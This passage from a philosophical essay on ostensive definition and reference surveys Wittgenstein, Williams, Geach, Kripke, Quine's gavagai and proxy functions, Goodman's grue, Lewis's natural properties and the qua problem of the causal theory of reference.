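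In the same discussion he mocks the idea of naming as a remarkable act of mind, "as it were a baptism of an object", and pictures a philosopher who stares at a thing and repeats its name over and over. Kripke's version has little in common with this except the word. Kripke's baptiser already speaks a language, states that she is naming a substance, and goes on to use the name as people use other names of substances.

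The argument is strong against the view that a momentary experience settles what a speaker means. It is weaker against the view that her intention does, if having an intention includes being ready to say and do certain things later. Siegel (2002), in *Perception in Demonstrative Reference*, argues that in the most basic uses of words like "that", an intention anchored in what the speaker perceives fixes the reference. Such an intention can easily be about one vase and not the one beside it. But intending the vase's colour and not its shape still takes preparation, because the speaker must already be able to treat colour and shape differently, for example by matching things in one respect while ignoring the other.

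### Training before definition

Children nevertheless learn to talk, and adults point at things for them. Wittgenstein imagines a tribe whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A builder calls out a word and his assistant brings a stone of that shape. The tribe's children learn the words from a teacher who points at the stones and says "slab" or "beam". Wittgenstein calls this "ostensive teaching" rather than ostensive definition, because the children cannot yet ask what anything is called, and he regards it as part of their training. Germans ordinarily use his word for training, *Abrichtung*, only of animals, and McBride notes that he chose it deliberately.

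The tribe's language contains only orders, and nobody in it asks for names or gives them. McBride concludes that a child who brings a beam when the builder calls "slab" has made a mistake but has not misinterpreted a definition, because nobody could have given one. Asking "What's that called?" and answering is a separate practice, which children also have to learn.

The pointing links the word to the stone, but the rest of the training determines how the children understand the word. If the adults had trained them to smash a slab at the call instead of fetching one, the same pointing would have led them to understand "slab" quite differently. Wittgenstein compares the pointing to joining a rod to a lever. This makes a brake only if the rest of the mechanism is there, and a lever on its own "may be anything, or nothing".

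Wittgenstein uses the distinction against Augustine, who, he says, describes the child as if it had come to a strange country already having a language, only not the one spoken there. That description does fit Russell's castaway in the French farmhouse.

Meredith Williams develops the argument into a regress in *The Significance of Learning in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (1994). The University of Warwick lecture notes *Peters and Initiation/ Williams and the 'courtesy' of elders* (2016) illustrate the reasoning with a man's name. A teacher points at him and says "This is N". The pupil could take "N" to name his shirt or his hair colour. The teacher can prevent this by saying "This person is N", but then the pupil must understand the sortal "person". If the teacher explains "person" by pointing, the ambiguity returns and she needs another sortal. If she leaves the sortal out, the pupil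 must supply it.

Supplying it takes a good deal of understanding. As the Warwick notes explain, a pupil who takes "N" for a man's name must see that "N is taller than Sally" makes sense and that "N is darker than Andy's hair" is odd. If he takes it for the name of a colour, the reverse is true. So the pupil must already know roughly how the word works, and he learns from the pointing only which sound goes with which thing. A general word demands even more, because he must also treat the thing in front of him as a standard for others. In *Blind Obedience* (2010), Williams calls the underlying difficulty the problem of "normative similarity", that is, what makes a new thing similar to the old one in the way that counts for using the word correctly.

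If a learner must already grasp a word's category to understand an ostensive definition, then nobody acquires their first categories that way, and pointing cannot be the first step into language. It can still work very well later, when a learner has the categories and lacks only the word. The argument does not prove that the learner must have a *word* for the category, or have learned the category from anyone. A child inclined to take new words as names for whole objects would get many definitions right, and psychologists have found that infants have some expectations about objects before they can talk.

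The regress therefore refutes the claim that the kind of naming scene Kripke and Putnam describe fully explains how words first come to stand for things. It doesn't refute Kripke or Putnam themselves, because their speakers already have the words "substance" and "liquid" before they name anything.

Williams looks to training for her own account of how the regress ends. This raises what the Warwick notes call a bootstrapping problem, because training starts with only the sort of responses that a trained animal has, yet it must produce a speaker who can use words correctly or incorrectly. Williams answers that adults extend a "courtesy" to the child by treating its sounds as requests and judgements before it can make any by itself. When a toddler says "milk", for example, her father hears a request and pours some.

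The Warwick notes object that courtesy cannot be enough, because some learners respond to it and others don't, and the difference must lie in the learners. This seems right, since people extend the same courtesy to parrots, which learn the sounds but do not become speakers. The training must work because of something in the child that neither pointing nor the adults' courtesy can supply.

### Geach's sortal and the mathematician's wife

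Peter Geach required a sortal even when the new word is a proper name. In *Mental Acts* (1957), he argued that "the same" has no meaning until the speaker supplies a general term, as in "the same man". Anyone who uses the name "Jones" must keep applying it to the same thing, and hence to the same man, so Geach concluded that being a man is part of what "Jones" means. In a later paper, *Some Problems about the Sense and Reference of Proper Names*, he assumes that every proper name goes with a general term that gives a "criterion of identity", the standard for counting something as the same thing again.

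Kripke presents Geach's view as an argument about pointing. Someone who points at Richard Nixon and says "Nixon" might be naming his nose, or a "time-slice" of him, the man as he is at one moment. W. V. Quine raised similar doubts about a rabbit and its parts. On this view, the speaker must say "that man" to rule out such readings. John Burgess, in *Satan, Baalzebub, and Peter Geach*, points out that this reconstruction goes well beyond Geach's text, which argues from the phrase "the same". He also sees a weakness in Geach's original argument, because a speaker could use "A is the same as B" to mean that A and B are the same thing of some sort, without knowing which sort.

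Kripke first replies, using the example of Lot and the angels, that a sortal can direct attention to a thing without being true of it. He adds that Dobbin might turn out not to be a horse despite looking like one, and that Hesperus is called the evening star but is a planet. Burgess offers Geach a partial defence. Geach needs the sortal only for its criterion of identity, and what makes an animal the same one the next day is presumably the same for horses and donkeys, so a mistake about Dobbin's species would not matter. Angels are a harder case, because Geach thought that the criterion for spirits differs from the criterion for human beings. He could use "person" to cover both, but if he also had to allow for robots, the sortal would convey almost nothing.

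Geach could instead insist that a false sortal makes the naming fail. Burgess supports this with the case of James Hogue, a thief of about thirty who got into Princeton by posing as a self-taught eighteen-year-old called Alexi Indris-Santana. Burgess finds it at least as natural to say that Indris-Santana never existed as to say that he was Hogue. But this is weak support for Geach, since Hogue was a man, and his life story was false, not the sortal.

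In his second reply, Kripke grants for the sake of argument that the first namer used a true sortal, and asks why later speakers should inherit it, since few people learn a name from someone pointing at its bearer. In his example, a mathematician's wife hears her husband muttering "Nancy" and wonders whether Nancy is a woman or a Lie group (a kind of mathematical object). She can use the name to ask about Nancy without knowing which of the two Nancy is.

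Burgess answers that people often use words they only partly understand. A colour-blind man can tell a decorator that his wife wants teal curtains while knowing only that teal is a colour. This answer allows the sortal to be part of the public meaning of "Nancy", but it means accepting that a speaker can refer to Nancy without knowing the sortal, which is what matters for a theory of reference.

As Burgess notes, Kripke takes no position on whether bare pointing is enough to single out an object. His replies therefore do not answer Wittgenstein. They also work better for names than for general words. Once the word "man" has drawn attention to Lot's guest, the namer can drop that word, because the name only has to stand for that individual. But if someone introducing "cat" drops the word "animal", she has singled out an individual without specifying a kind for "cat" to stand for.

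### Following a thing without knowing what it is

If the word "men" helped Lot name his guests although it was false of them, something other than its truth must have picked them out. Presumably Lot could see them. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, try to explain how seeing a thing can fix what "that" refers to without any concept. They think something must fix reference without concepts, because a theory that explains reference by descriptions explains one representation by another and never explains how any of them connects to the world.

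According to Raftopoulos and Müller, when a person looks at a scene, the visual system divides it into separate things and opens an "object-file" for some of them. An object-file is a mental record that tracks one thing, mainly by its position and movement, and can later include details such as colour and shape. The person recognises the thing as a house or a cat only after that. Raftopoulos and Müller call the first step *individuation* and the recognition *identification*, and argue that individuation requires no concept of what the thing is, or even the concept of an object.

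Their main evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Pylyshyn and Storm published in 1988. The experimenters marked some of a group of identical objects at the start, and then all the objects moved about independently. Participants were able to keep track of the marked ones. Since the objects did not differ in colour or shape, participants had to rely on the paths that the objects took.

In their 2002 paper, Raftopoulos and Müller attributed individuation to attention. In *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference* (2006), they attributed it to a stage of vision before attention, because attention brings in memory and concepts. They were disagreeing with the philosopher John Campbell. According to Brinck's review of *Reference and Consciousness*, Campbell holds that to know what "that" refers to is to be acquainted with the thing, and he explains this acquaintance by conscious attention.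 The disagreement matters for the theory of vision, but on either view a person can single out a thing before applying a sortal to it.

This answers Geach well over short periods. Someone watching a speck in the sky may take it for a bird, then a kite, then a drone, and regard it all along as one thing. She can follow it before she can say what kind of thing it is. *Object files, anchoring, sortals and the problem of singular perception* (2006) also uses a flying object that is hard to classify, and argues that tracking without concepts is compatible with identification by sortals.

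Tracking does not last, however. Raftopoulos and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher Brian Loar. Two men see a stranger on the train every morning and then, one evening, see him on television without recognising him. They say that one of the men has two files for the stranger because he has not followed him from the train to the studio. People have to be able to keep using a name across such gaps, so they need some way of recognising its bearer again, or of relying on others who can.

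The listener also has to single out the same thing as the speaker, and the gesture helps with this. In *Semantically Empty Gestures*, Salmon (2018) imagines pointing at one of several books and saying "That is a great monograph". He argues that the word "that" by itself designates the book, and that the gesture is part of the context, where it serves as a guide to the book he intends.

Wittgenstein could accept all this. He distinguished pointing at a chair and not a table from pointing at a thing's shape and not its colour, and his difficulty was with the second kind of pointing. Object-files help with the chair but much less with "two", since a listener may track each nut perfectly without realising that the word concerns how many there are. Nor do they explain "sepia". Vision can register a thing's colour without concepts, as Raftopoulos and Müller point out, but it also registers the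 shape, and nothing in the object-file determines which the speaker is naming.

Raftopoulos and Müller describe their account as only a first step, but they think it captures how words such as "gold" get their reference, since Kripke treats the naming of gold much like the naming of a star. For a star, singling out the object may be enough. But a prospector who keeps her eye on a nugget has the same object-file whether she is introducing "gold", "metal" or "nugget". Similarly, if a speaker keeps pointing at the cat as it leaves the mat and goes under the sofa, an observer can tell that the speaker does not mean the mat. However, the observer would follow the cat in the same way if the new word were "tabby" or "mammal".

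## Whether pointing at more examples settles the meaning

A speaker who points at one tabby leaves open whether her new word means "tabby", "cat" or "mammal". She can rule out some of these meanings by pointing at more examples. If she points at a ginger cat and repeats the word, it does not mean "tabby". If she points at a dog and says the word does not apply to it, it does not mean "mammal" either. Parents teach words this way, and it usually works. But how much each example rules out depends on which meanings the learner was prepared to consider.

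### Counting what the examples rule out

Suppose that animals differ only in whether they are small, furry, striped and tailed, which gives 2⁴ = 16 types of animal. Suppose also that the learner expects every word to follow a rule that, for each feature, can require it, require its absence or allow either. "Small and furry", for example, allows animals with or without stripes and tails. There are 3⁴ = 81 such rules.

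The speaker points at a small, furry, striped animal with a tail and says "cat". For each of these four features, the rule for "cat" can now either require it or ignore it, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules. She then points at a small, furry animal without stripes or a tail and says "cat" again. The rule therefore cannot require stripes or a tail, so 4 rules remain: "small and furry", "small", "furry" and an empty rule that counts every animal as a cat.

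Pointing at more small, furry animals would leave the same 4 rules, but counterexamples can rule out some of these. If the speaker points at a bear and says "not a cat", she rules out "furry" and the empty rule, and if she does the same with a frog, she rules out "small". Four examples have then reduced 81 rules to one, but only because they were well chosen. If every cat the learner sees is on a mat and nothing else is, "on a mat" fits the examples as well as "cat" does. Image classifiers sometimes learn this kind of wrong rule.

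Suppose instead that the learner will consider any grouping of the sixteen types, however odd. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 groupings, and the same four examples are consistent with 4,096 of them. A learner who considers only the 81 rules has therefore excluded the other 65,455 groupings before the speaker points at anything.

In the room with ten things, once the speaker has labelled four of them, 64 of the 1,024 possible extensions are left. Any given unlabelled thing is in 32 of those and left out of the other 32. The split was just as even before she labelled anything. If she labels nine things, two extensions remain, one with the tenth thing and one without it. So a learner with no preference among groupings learns nothing about the things the speaker hasn't labelled. Counterexamples do not help, since they are only more labels. Weighing the remaining groupings by probability, as Bayesian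 theories of word learning do, helps only if the learner starts by giving some groupings more weight than others.

### Grue

People expect a general word to stand for a property that things share, but the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that examples and this expectation together are not enough to settle the word's meaning.

Goodman defined a colour word, "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green and therefore also grue, and no stone has to change colour for this to be true.

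Goodman was interested in prediction, and asked why the emeralds seen so far support "all emeralds are green" rather than "all emeralds are grue". The example also applies to teaching. Suppose a speaker points at a thousand emeralds and calls each one "green". A learner who takes the word to mean "grue" will agree with her about all of them, and about everything she points at and calls "not green". The two will disagree only about things that nobody examines until 2100.

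Goodman argued that whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with. He was replying to the objection that "grue" is not a real property because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before 2100 and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then.

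His own solution was that "green" is better "entrenched", meaning that people have often used it, or words with the same extension, in successful predictions. This may explain why adults reason with "green", but it cannot explain how children come to prefer green to grue when learning their first colour words, because they have not yet made predictions in words.

### An inborn sense of similarity

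Learners must therefore favour some groupings before anyone shows them an example. W. V. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that people are born with such preferences. In his illustration, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, because the ellipse resembles the circle more. Quine says that without some such ordering by similarity, nobody could acquire a habit, since all stimuli would be equally alike.

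Similarity can turn a few examples into an unlimited extension. In the same essay, Quine considers a kind that someone specifies with a "paradigm" *a* and a "foil" *b*:

*x* belongs to the kind ⇔ *x* is more similar to *a* than *b* is.

If a tabby is the paradigm and a fox is the foil, the kind contains everything that is more like the tabby than the fox is. Pointing at these two animals is then enough to sort every animal, provided that speaker and learner agree about what resembles what. This works less well for "red", because a red ball is in most ways more like a blue ball than like a red fire engine. The learner must also discover that only resemblance in colour counts, and several paradigms of different shapes will help.

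In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that natural selection explains why our inborn standards of similarity fit the world, since a sense of similarity that leads to good predictions helps a creature survive. He adds that people revise these standards as they grow up, and that science eventually replaces the animal sense of similarity with standards that depend on theory.

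As a behaviourist about language, Quine tried to explain it through people's observable responses. *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020) raises the problem of how a behaviourist can use similarity to explain those responses. If the only evidence that a child finds two things similar is that she responds to them in the same way, the explanation seems circular. A psychologist can largely avoid this circularity by measuring what a child finds similar in one task and using the result to predict her responses in another.

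The account is most convincing about how words are taught. A child and her parents belong to the same species, so they tend to group things in the same way, and a few examples are enough for her to guess what her parents mean. It explains less well how "gold" first got an extension that excludes pyrites, which looks much like gold. Scientific standards of similarity separate the two, but those standards are not innate.

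### Gavagai

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, had already given a more radical argument, which applies even if people share exactly the same sense of similarity. Quine imagines a linguist studying a language that has no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". Later the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations, and finds that people assent when a rabbit is in view and dissent when none is.

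Quine allows the linguist to translate the one-word sentence "Gavagai" as a remark that a rabbit is there, but he denies that this settles what the *term* "gavagai" is true of. The term may be true of rabbits, of undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or of rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Or it may be a name rather than a general term, and refer to the scattered whole that all the world's rabbits make up or to the abstract quality of rabbithood.

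Whenever a rabbit is present, so are rabbit parts, a rabbit stage, a portion of the scattered whole and an instance of rabbithood, so anyone who points at one of them points at them all. This problem is worse than the one with "tabby", which a ginger cat resolves, or the one with "grue", which waiting until 2100 would resolve, because no example could be a gavagai on one of these translations without involving a gavagai on the others.

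The linguist might point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the answer is yes, "gavagai" does not seem to mean a rabbit part, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But to ask the question, she must already know which words in the language mean "the same". If the expression she used means "belongs with", her informant has said only that the ear belongs with the foot, which is true of two parts of one rabbit. Asking whether there is one gavagai or two raises the same problem, because she must first know how to translate the numerals and the plural.

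For this reason Quine distinguishes resemblance from numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. An experimenter can train an animal to find out which things it treats as alike. But the rabbit and the rabbit stage resemble the same things, and differ in what counts as one of them and what counts as the same one again.

### Why "sepia" is easier than "rabbit"

In his lectures "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine contrasted two words to show exactly where pointing fails. He thought someone could learn one of them, "sepia", from samples even without Wittgenstein's hint that it is a colour word. The learner would then need many more samples, to rule out shapes and materials and to find out which shades count, but samples and an inborn sense of similarity could eventually teach him the word.

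Pointing at more examples can settle the meaning of "sepia" because a learner who knows which parts of a scene the word covers has nothing left to learn about it. "Rabbit" is a sortal, so a person who has mastered it also knows where one rabbit ends and another begins. Ten rabbits crowded into a hutch fill exactly the same space as all their undetached parts put together, so a learner could mark out that space correctly every time without knowing whether the word applies ten times or thousands of times. People need plurals, numerals and words such as "same" and "another" to express the difference. Quine concluded that pointing alone can never teach a word like "rabbit".

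Quine also gave an example from a real language, Japanese. To say "five oxen", a speaker uses a numeral, a classifier and a noun. The classifier is a short word, in this case the one for animals. On one analysis, it goes with the numeral to make a special form of "five" for counting animals, and the noun is true of each ox. On another, it goes with the noun, as in "five head of cattle", and the noun stands for cattle in general, much as "water" stands for a liquid. Both analyses translate the whole phrase correctly, and Quine held that no fact about how Japanese speakers talk makes only one of them right.

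The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that the ability to tell objects apart is probably built in, which would make "apple" easier to learn than "yellow". If so, children will expect "rabbit" to apply to whole animals long before they can count. This does not refute Quine, who asked what makes that expectation correct, but the answer matters little for teaching. A child who thought that "rabbit" meant a rabbit stage, and that "same" meant "belongs with", would never say anything that an adult could correct, so by the ordinary standard of agreeing with everyone else, she would know the word. Quine's argument casts doubt on the other use of ostensive definition, which is to give a word a definite extension in the first place.

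### Combining "gavagai" with "white"

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), the British philosopher Gareth Evans replied that Quine had relied too much on questions about sameness. Evans argued that the evidence for what a term is true of comes mainly from how the term combines with other predicates.

Suppose the linguist translates one of the language's words as "white", and people assent to "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit but dissent when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", they should assent in the second case too, because the foot is a white undetached rabbit part. So "gavagai" seems to mean "rabbit". The translation "rabbit stage" has a similar problem with "this gavagai has grown", because a stage that lasts only a moment does not grow.

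A defender of Quine can keep the translation "rabbit part" by translating the word for "white" as "part of a white animal". The foot is not part of a white animal, so the speakers' dissent is no longer surprising. But people also apply the word to huts and clouds, and the translation has to cover those uses too. Evans argued that a theory of meaning should explain how people understand new combinations of familiar words. Translating the words as "white" and "rabbit" explains this simply, while the rival translation needs complications that correspond to nothing speakers have learned.

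Whether this succeeds depends on what one expects from a translation. Quine required only that it fit everything people would say and do, and the adjusted translation still does. Evans also required it to explain their ability to speak. His requirement seems reasonable, since linguists generally prefer the theory that explains new sentences without special clauses. It makes rabbit parts a poor candidate, but it doesn't work against a later version of the argument.

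### Cats and cherries

Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, describes how Quine and Donald Davidson came to rely on "proxy functions". A proxy function assigns each object exactly one other object as its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. For example, it may assign to each thing its "cosmic complement", the entire physical universe apart from that thing. One then reinterprets every word at once, so that each name stands for the proxy of its old bearer and each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it was true of before.

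Nimtz takes an example from Putnam that assumes there are exactly as many cats as cherries. A function swaps each cat with a cherry and leaves everything else alone. On the resulting interpretation, "Felix" names a cherry and "cat" is true of cherries, so "Felix is a cat" is still true. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. If the swap is made in every possible situation, sentences keep their truth conditions too. Pointing doesn't rule out the new interpretation, because that interpretation also applies to the word "this". A speaker who points at a thousand cats and says "this is a cat" each time only adds a thousand sentences that are true on both interpretations.

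Evans's test no longer helps against proxy functions. Let "gavagai" be true of the cosmic complements of rabbits, and "white" of the cosmic complements of white things. If the only rabbit in sight is brown with a white foot, its complement is not the complement of a white thing, and the foot's complement is not the complement of a rabbit. "White gavagai" is therefore false, just as "white rabbit" is. The words for counting and identity need no adjustment either, because the function pairs things one to one. Rabbits cannot be paired one to one with their parts, since each rabbit has many. According to Nimtz, this is why objections to the rabbit-part example do not affect proxy functions, and why Quine all but dropped his original argument.

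Nimtz replies to Quine and Davidson while accepting their assumption that only observable behaviour determines meaning. Behaviour includes more than which sentences people accept. Some utterances are tied to particular situations or parts of them, and use involves causal dependencies. The part of the scene where the cat is prompts a speaker to say "this is a cat", and a cherry in a distant orchard plays no role. Nimtz concludes that only reference relations based on rather exceptional proxy functions are compatible with how people use language and, more tentatively, that there are facts about reference after all.

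This rules out the cherries. It is harder to see how it could rule out a proxy that is always exactly where the original is, such as the region of space and time that a cat fills during its life, since a speaker who points at either one points at the same place.

### Whether the argument refutes itself

Many philosophers have suspected that Quine's conclusion cannot be stated. If no fact determines whether "cat" refers to cats or to cherries, then no fact determines what the words used to state the conclusion refer to either, so it is unclear what someone who states it is claiming.

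*Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* (2025) argues that several versions of this charge misdescribe the indeterminacy thesis. The paper takes the thesis to be that there is no fact of the matter about which objects names refer to, or which sets of objects are the extensions of predicates, so "London" might refer to the English city or to a dormant volcano in Africa. Some versions of the charge treat the thesis as relying on determinate reference and determinate thoughts about particular objects. Others confuse it with eliminativism, the view that there is no such thing as reference.

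George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, defends Quine against a related paradox. Quine says that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, but that he could correctly interpret his neighbour Smith's "rabbit" as referring to something else, such as cabbages, even though Smith speaks exactly as he does. George replies that for Quine, a claim about what Smith refers to is only a claim about how to translate Smith's words into one's own. If two translations fit all the observable facts equally well, no further fact could make either one wrong. Quine does not translate when he uses his own language, so "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is as trivial there as "'rabbits are herbivores' is true if and only if rabbits are herbivores".

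This frees Quine from contradiction, but Nimtz objects that if such trivialities were all there is to reference, it is hard to see how reference could be indeterminate. Anyone who takes reference to be a real relation between words and things, as Kripke and Putnam did in their accounts of gold and water, will want to know which things "rabbit" is related to. Quine's answer that it refers to rabbits, whatever they are, does not identify those things.

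George stresses that consistency is also no evidence that the thesis is true. He thinks Quine's argument goes wrong early, in its use of "assent". Quine could not mean inner agreement, because he admitted only publicly observable evidence about meaning. Quine once suggested identifying assent with activity in the motor muscles, but that is rarely publicly observable either. If George is right, the linguist who records that her informant assents to "Gavagai?" has already interpreted him, so she has not collected the neutral data the argument requires.

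### Natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis accepted that use alone leaves too many possible interpretations. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), he argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, and that more natural properties are more eligible to be meanings. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and a property is less natural the longer and more complicated its definition in terms of the fundamental ones has to be. On this view, the right interpretation of a language is the one that best combines naturalness with fit to use.

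Lewis's appeal to naturalness works very well against arbitrary groupings. Four objects picked at random from a room share nothing worth mentioning, so the group they form is a poor candidate for the meaning of any word, even if it fits the examples perfectly. "Grue" is a worse candidate than "green" for a similar reason, since two grue things may have different colours. Defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen" does not change this, because on Lewis's view naturalness does not depend on which words a person learned first.

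Cherries are about as natural a group as cats, so naturalness gives no reason to prefer cats if we consider only the word "cat". But swapping cats and cherries makes the groups picked out by other words less natural. "Furry", which was true of cats, dogs and rabbits, becomes true of cherries, dogs and rabbits, and "grows on trees" becomes true of apples and cats. Naturalness therefore counts against the cherries only if we apply it to the interpretation of a whole language, not to one word at a time.

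Putnam anticipated proposals of this kind and argued that any theory of what fixes reference consists of more words, which can be reinterpreted in the same way. If someone says that "cat" refers to the more natural group, a proxy function can give "natural" a new meaning that makes the sentence true. Lewis replied that his proposal requires an interpretation to actually assign natural properties, and that making the sentence "our words stand for natural properties" come out true is not enough. His reply seems correct, and Nimtz can say the same about causes. The cat's actual effect on the speaker limits the interpretation of "cat", whatever "effect" might mean on some other interpretation.

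Rabbit stages are a harder case for Lewis, because he held that objects that last through time are made up of briefer stages. On that view a stage is hardly less natural than a rabbit, so he has to rely instead on evidence about use, such as people saying that a rabbit has grown.

Naturalness is also a feature of the world that a learner cannot see. It could give "gold" a definite extension even if nobody yet knows how to identify it, which suits Kripke's baptiser. But it will help a child guess what "cat" means only if her sense of similarity follows it closely enough. Naturalness also does not always single out one group. Biologists count both cats and mammals as natural groups, and a speaker who points only at cats has given examples of both.

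## Settling which of the object's kinds is being named

An explorer in Australia points at a spiny animal and says "I name this kind of thing 'echidna'". The animal is an echidna, but it is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate. If the explorer's word names monotremes, it also applies to the platypus, and if it names vertebrates, it applies to trout. As with cats and mammals, she could not settle which of these kinds the word names by pointing at more echidnas or by adding that she means a natural kind.

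The philosopher Kim Sterelny called this the "qua problem" in 1983, and *Language and Reality*, his 1987 textbook with Michael Devitt, made it widely known. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the problem is to say what makes it true that the explorer named the animal as an echidna and not as a mammal. It is a problem for the causal theory of reference, which holds that a word refers through causal and historical links between its uses and its referent. These links start with a grounding, an act that ties the word to its referent through direct contact. But the explorer is in contact with a single animal that is an echidna, a monotreme and a mammal.

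### What the naming leaves open

Someone who points at a kitten and says "Felix" might be naming the kitten or one of its properties. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, notes that Sterelny raised this problem and two further versions of it. If the speaker is naming an individual, something must determine that it is the whole kitten rather than the kitten without its hair or a time-slice of it. If she is naming a property, something must determine that it is being a cat rather than being a mammal, being soft or being orange. For a general word, the question is which property is being named, and most of the proposed solutions address that question.

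Pointing also leaves open which individual is being named. *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić 2019) discusses Devitt's example of a cat called Nana. Someone might name her after seeing only the part of her that shows around a corner, but "Nana" names the whole cat.

The qua problem is to explain what determines whether the explorer's word applies to the platypus, and it arises even if she never talks to anyone. She could tell a hearer which kind she meant, but if she died before meeting anyone, her word would still either have applied to the platypus or not, unless the matter was indeterminate. Quine thought that no fact settles such questions. Devitt and Sterelny do not doubt that people can name echidnas without naming all mammals, but they think a theory of reference has to explain how.

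A causal theorist can't simply answer that the explorer intended to name echidnas. Many causal theorists hope to use natural science to explain how words and thoughts come to be about things, and her intention is already about echidnas, so it needs the same explanation.

### Adding a description

In Devitt and Sterelny's hybrid theory, fixing reference takes both causal contact and a true description. The namer must think of what she sees under some general term, such as "animal". As Papic explains, the description need not fit only one thing, because causal contact helps pick out the referent. "That animal species" could describe any of a million species, but the speaker is looking at a member of only one. The requirement applies only to groundings. People who pick up a word from others need no true description, and Jutronić mentions that people referred to whales while thinking of them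 as fish.

It is harder to say how much the description must contain. "Animal" excludes the spines, the colour and the ground under the explorer's find, but echidnas, monotremes and mammals are all kinds of animal. To choose between them, she must also have a level of classification in mind. "Species" is too narrow, because she has seen only one of the four living species of echidna. She would need something like the biologist's notion of a family, which people lacked for most of the time they have been naming animals.

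Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, criticise a related proposal, on which the speaker intends a certain level and the object's essence at that level determines which kind the word names. They object that this works only if all natural kinds form a single hierarchy. Their counterexample is the Newtonian fluid, a fluid whose viscosity stays the same however fast someone stirs it. Both physics and chemistry include such fluids in their classifications. Water and air are both Newtonian fluids, so a speaker who points at water and thinks of a level has not yet settled which classification the level belongs to. The objection has less force for animals, since biologists do arrange them in nested groups.

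Requiring a true description also brings back a risk that causal theorists wanted to avoid. If the first person to name cats thought of them as "that animal species", and they turned out to be Kripke's demons, the naming would have failed and there would be no cats, contrary to what Kripke thought. The hybrid theorist can reduce this risk by using the word "creature" instead, but only by leaving more kinds that the name could refer to.

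### Where the first descriptions come from

"Animal" and "species" are themselves general words, so the hybrid theory faces a regress like the one Williams found in explaining sortals by pointing. Raatikainen raises the same difficulty for descriptivists in *Indeterminacy and reference*, because the descriptions in a speaker's mind probably contain mental counterparts of names and kind words. The regress can end only at something that refers without a description.

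Devitt and Sterelny looked for such a starting point in perception. They suggested that a perceptual state represents whatever natural selection has given it the function of representing. Sterelny had used the example of colour vision. The light that reaches the eye from a red surface varies with the time of day, but the visual system compensates, because its function is to keep track of the surface. Someone who forms a concept of red by looking is therefore representing a colour, not an intensity of light. In the same way, "rabbit" would be grounded in rabbits because the grounding involves a perceptual state whose function is to represent them.

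Jutronić considers this the most promising solution, especially the version the philosopher Karen Neander published in 2017. Neander holds that a frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, rather than a fly as a fly, because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things. She restricts her theory to perception below the level of concepts, and leaves open how to get from there to sophisticated human thought.

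A perceptual state whose function is only to represent something small, dark and moving does not single out flies, let alone distinguish echidnas from monotremes in general. If none of the explorer's ancestors ever met an echidna, natural selection cannot have given her a perceptual state whose function is to represent one. Biological functions could end the regress by supplying colours, shapes and movements from which people build descriptions, but they do not show how the word for a new animal gets attached to one kind.

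### Samples, foils and a hidden cause

Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed a hybrid theory in 2000 that needs no word like "animal" or "species". Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, quotes their rule in full. The namer has some samples and some foils, which are things that the word is not to cover. She also has a list of properties φ₁, …, φₙ. Every sample has all of these properties, and every foil lacks at least one. Then, for a new word *F*:

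Something is *F* if and only if it has the inner constitution that helps cause each of φ₁, …, φₙ in every sample and that no foil has.

Suppose someone introduces "gold" with a few nuggets as samples, pyrites and silver as foils, and a list of properties that includes being soft, ductile and yellow. Having atomic number 79 helps cause all three properties in the nuggets, and neither foil has it. Being a metal also helps make the nuggets soft and ductile, but silver is a metal too, so the rule excludes that wider kind. The namer doesn't need to know anything about atoms. She only assumes that her samples share an inner constitution, and if they don't, the word refers to nothing.

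The rule also works for the demon cats. If the list for "cat" contains having fur, purring and catching mice, the demons have all these properties, so whatever inner nature makes them purr is the nature of cats. Kripke's blue gold is a harder case. If the list for "gold" includes being yellow, and the nuggets only look yellow, no sample has every property on the list. The namer can avoid this problem by listing "looks yellow to us" instead.

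Whether the rule picks out a single kind depends on the foils, however. Suppose that the namer of cats has a dog as her only foil. Cats share part of their inherited constitution with lions and the rest of the cat family, and another part is found only in cats. Both parts help to cause cats' fur, whiskers and hunting, and the dog lacks both. The rule works only if there is one such constitution, and here there are two. Adding a lion to the foils would exclude the wider one, but a namer who has never heard of lions cannot do this. She could instead add small size to her list of properties, since what cats share with lions does not make them small. Whether "cat" covers lions would then depend on which properties she happened to list.

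### Learning to recognise the kind

Sterelny's 1983 article had suggested a different solution, in which the namer must be able to reliably tell members of the kind from other things and must have in mind some of what they do, such as catching mice in the case of cats. Telling members from non-members is a skill, like recognising a shape, so it does not require a description. In 1998, Jessica Brown defended another account based on recognitional capacities.

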